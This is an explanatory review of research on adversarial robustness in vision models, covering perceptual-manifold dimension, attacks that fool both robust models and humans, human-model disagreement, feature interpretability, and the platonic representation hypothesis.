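Adversarial training makes image models more like people in one respect, since the changes that still fool them begin to fool people too. But robust models disagree with people about many unusual images, and larger robust models agree with people no more than smaller ones do. There is little evidence about size alone, because most relevant studies compare training methods at one or two model sizes.

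### The images a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a network would confidently call a cat, including images that no camera would ever produce. For a class $c$, they define the network's "perceptual manifold" as the set

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and $D$ is the number of pixel values.

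The set is far too large to list, so they sampled from it. Each sample starts as noise, with every pixel value drawn at random. Gradient ascent then changes the noise to raise the probability of "cat", while keeping every pixel value within the allowed range. It stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

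$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in each of nine others, the ratio is only 3.6, because one direction accounts for half of the total variance.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs of the class |
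|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and required a similarity of at least 0.6 between image and caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption, and noise scores about 0.25. The sampled images all looked like noise, yet they scored far higher than real photographs usually do. The set of images that met the threshold for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the set for "bedroom".

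A set that extends in nearly every direction should lie close to any image. In a room, a point can be away from a flat sheet in only one direction, but away from a thin wire in two. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the effect for an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions at a random place in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

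where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term is the distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance is about 500 when $d$ is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

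If this explains adversarial examples, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. The distance from random noise to the set also grew as the dimension fell. A smaller group of ImageNet models showed the same trends.

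A few of the samples from robust networks look like real objects, but almost all the others look like noise, even for the most robust networks. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, people can recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose sets have participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 60% robust accuracy, they can recognise only dog and horse, whose sets have participation ratios of 289 to 307. They can't recognise any samples for a network with 43% robust accuracy, where the participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

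### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The correlation fits the argument, but the causation could also run the other way. Pure noise has a participation ratio equal to the number of pixel values. If a network is easy to fool, gradient ascent needs only a tiny change to reach 90% confidence, so the finished sample is still close to the noise it started from. The measured dimension is then near the maximum because the network is fragile. A robust network needs larger and more organised changes, which make the samples less like noise and lower the ratio.

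Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search starting from real photographs and found that the distance to the set was only slightly shorter than from noise. This supports their claim about distance but doesn't settle the claim about dimension, because samples that start from photographs and barely change would presumably have a participation ratio almost as low as that of photographs.

The fixed 90% confidence threshold is another problem, because standard networks often classify CIFAR-10 test images with at least 95% confidence, whereas robust networks have 60% to 70% confidence in the images they classify correctly. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 would shrink its set of high-confidence images without changing its answers or its robust accuracy. Part of the fall in dimension may therefore reflect lower confidence.

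The distances are also hard to reconcile with the size of the changes attackers make. An attacker who moves all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 changes the image by a squared length of about 3, far less than the 50 in the ellipsoid calculation. By the same formula, an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 470, and one with 10 dimensions is at about 510. The most robust networks should then be almost as safe as a network whose sets had the dimension of real photographs, yet even the best misclassify more than a quarter of test images at 8/255. An attacker only needs some wrong class to come first, not to reach 90% confidence, so the distance that matters is much shorter than the one Salvatore and colleagues measured.

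The frog set of the network with 43% robust accuracy has almost as high a dimension as a standard network's. A network can evidently gain a good deal of robustness without a large fall in dimension, though it may need one to gain more.

The human figures of 10 and 20 don't measure quite the same thing as the network figures either. They come from photographs, but people also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and pictures covered in faint noise. If we counted every image that a person would confidently call a cat, the human set would extend in many more directions. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) measures human perception more directly. Its software alters a reference picture in several directions, chosen using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and keeps adjusting the size of the change according to whether a participant can still tell the two pictures apart. People were worse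 at noticing changes based on the network's early layers than changes based on its later ones, which suggests that even a robust network matches human vision less well on fine detail.

These objections weaken the causal claim more than the basic observation. Standard networks confidently classify countless images of noise as a particular object, and people don't. Salvatore and colleagues also argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But a network that ignores faint patterns would need large, structured changes before it became confident, which would shrink its set. The two accounts may describe the same weakness, one through the patterns a network uses and the other through the shape of the resulting sets.

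The CLIP result also provides little evidence about the effect of scale. It shows that the mismatch persists after web-scale pretraining, but Salvatore and colleagues tested only one CLIP model. They would need to test several sizes of one model family, all trained on the same data, to find out whether the dimension falls as models grow.

### Attacks that fool robust models and people

If adversarial training removes a model's reliance on patterns people can't perceive, the attacks that still work should change something people can see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) with four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at different budgets. They used each version to alter photographs of animals. People then saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine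 categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

The changes made with the standard model had almost no effect on people. When the changes were made with a model adversarially trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, using an attack budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a real picture of the target animal within the same budget did not have this effect, and neither did random changes of that size. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

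The budget of 30 is much larger than the usual ones. Spread evenly, it moves each pixel value by about 20 of its 255 brightness steps, and its total length is five times the maximum for a 4/255 attack. A change also had to be about twice as large to cause as many mistakes in people as in a robust model. But on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, attacks of only 8/255 on a robust network sometimes changed what people saw.

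*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found a weaker effect in an earlier experiment. Adversarial changes made people choose the wrong class more often when they had little time to look. As a control, the experiment used the same changes turned upside down, which kept their overall statistics but no longer lined up with the picture. People must therefore have been reacting to how the pattern fitted the image, not just to a loss of quality.

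Robust models also share weaknesses with one another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input different classifiers remain sensitive to. The similarity is consistently positive between robust classifiers, but near zero between two standard classifiers or between a standard and a robust one. As a result, plain PGD examples transfer well among robust models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models transfer better than those made with standard models, especially to other robust models, and attributes this to more meaningful features the models share.

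These experiments show that the training method affects which patterns a model relies on. Gaziv and colleagues used the same architecture throughout, so their result can't show whether a larger model would come closer to human perception without adversarial training.

### Robust models still disagree with people

Two observers can be fooled by some of the same changes to images and still divide images into different categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images that robust models classify differently, then asked people which classification was right.

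The researchers took four ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42% and 62% at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, they searched the output of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, for an image that one classifier confidently called, say, a lion and the other a race car. This gave 1,008 images. Ten people then chose between the two classes for each image.

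Ten people classified each image, and the majority choice of the other nine matched a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Even on images that all ten people classified the same way, each classifier agreed with them only about half the time.

Those four figures had to average 50%, because two classifiers give opposite answers for every image and a person's choice always matches exactly one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

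Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Two models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so the models were not converging on a shared, non-human way of classifying the images. Models with more parameters or higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, but a comparison of 17 models could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

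These pictures are far from ordinary photographs, and adversarial training only controls what a model does within a small distance of its training images. Reznik and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust model can respond to visible features in images close to a photograph of a dog and still place the boundary between dogs and lions very differently from people. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports a related result for ordinary images: as models become more robust, their internal mechanisms become more alike but their predictions agree less. It traces the difference to the final classification layers.

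### Are more human-like models harder to attack?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 models from Brain-Score, a project that compares vision models with brains and behaviour. They used perturbation budgets of only 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, because larger ones would have reduced too many models' accuracy to zero. They then compared each model's robust accuracy with its scores on 106 benchmarks.

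Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest budget. Performance on a mixed group of practical tests, such as recognising objects in low-contrast pictures, explained the most, up to 27%. Scores on many of the individual behaviour benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets.

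The benchmarks that predicted robustness well mostly concerned texture and shape. Some use images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, and models that classified by outline were harder to attack. Others compare how a model and the brain's early visual areas respond to natural textures. With 106 benchmarks and three attack budgets, a few strong correlations could appear by chance, but several separate tests of shape and texture showed the same pattern.

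This fits the idea that networks rely on small fragments of objects that an attacker can easily imitate. But it is a correlation across very different models, and something else about their training could have produced both the preference for shape and the robustness. A model can also resemble people in its answers to ordinary pictures for reasons unrelated to its worst-case behaviour, which may be why overall similarity is such a weak guide to robustness.

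### Can people interpret the features of more capable models?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can make sense of the individual features in six vision transformers. Two of the models had ordinary supervised training, and the other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) had broader pretraining. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model and selected those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of ImageNet pictures.

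For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

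| Model | Training | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four models are the same size as ViT-B, and people found the features of all four harder to interpret. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they did worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were.

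Models that performed better on standard vision tasks did not have more interpretable features. The correlation between the pointing score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant with six models. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off. Colin and colleagues also suggest that broad pretraining may produce "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people.

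People understood features better when each one responded to a small, definite part of the picture. This was the strongest predictor the study found, and its rank correlation with the pointing score was 0.91. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and its pointing score is almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's.

A feature may be robust even if people can't interpret it. One that responds to the mood of a scene might be hard to locate or describe, but no small change to the image could reverse its response. A feature that responds to dogs' noses is easy to name, yet an attacker might still trigger it with a change too faint to see. Colin and colleagues didn't attack the models, so their study can't show how often interpretability and robustness go together.

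It also provides almost no evidence about size. Its only size comparison is between the two supervised models, and the larger one was easier to interpret.

### The case for convergence

The platonic representation hypothesis is the best-known reason to expect models to become more like people as they grow. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are all converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same event, and models that learn enough from either should form similar representations of that event.

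Huh and colleagues measure similarity by asking whether two models agree about which inputs are alike. For each input $x$, they list its $k$ nearest neighbours according to model $f$ and according to model $g$, and calculate the share that appears on both lists:

$$\frac{|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|}{k}$$

If each list has ten pictures and the lists share four, the score for that input is 0.4. The final score is the average over all inputs.

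Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were much more similar to each other than those that performed badly were. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models when the vision models received pictures from Wikipedia and the language models received the matching captions.

They give several reasons why scale might cause this. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. A model that must do many tasks also has fewer usable representations, since each must work for all the tasks. The argument extends to people because brains have to make sense of the same world, and Huh and colleagues cite evidence that network activity resembles brain activity. If models and brains are converging on one representation, a large enough model should see roughly as people do.

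Part of the measured convergence is probably an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. For CKA, a popular measure, the score of two unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they have more layers that could match by chance.

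To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data gave. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The similarity in nearest neighbours remained, although the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Neighbour lists are less prone to the problem because two unrelated models, whatever their width, will share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

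Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so the question of convergence in overall structure remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and overall similarity hard to interpret.

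### Converging on what?

Two models could agree fully about nearest neighbours and still both fail under attack, because they could still use non-robust features. The comparison uses unaltered pictures, in which a faint pattern may contribute so little to the representation that it hardly affects which pictures are neighbours. An attacker can make the same pattern much stronger.

Agreement between vision and language models is similarly incomplete evidence. People write captions about what they notice, so a language model can't learn about textures too faint to see. If a vision model's representation comes to resemble a language model's, that is good evidence that the vision model has learned what people see, but it may still use other information too. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the hypothesis's four proponents, makes a related objection in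 Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). He notes that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, while most data have features that don't translate.

Quanta Magazine points out that models trained on the same images may also become more alike because they all get better at learning the quirks of those images. Convergence between models with different training data is better evidence that they are learning something about the world. But almost all vision models learn from digital photographs, which may contain predictive patterns that the human eye doesn't register.

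The argument about many tasks can support either expectation. As a model takes on more tasks, it should rely less on a faint pattern that helps with only one, but it would keep a faint pattern that helps with many, and a more accurate statistical model of photographs ought to include that pattern. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may not converge fully if their sensors record different information. For example, touch can convey shape but not colour. Eyes and cameras also record different information, since an image file stores differences of a single brightness step that people can't see. Vision models could therefore converge with each other on features that people lack.

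If those shared features are fragile, adversarial examples should transfer better between models as both become larger and more capable. No study has varied the size of both models while keeping their data the same. Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 can't settle the question, because the CLIP encoders used to make the adversarial images stayed the same size.
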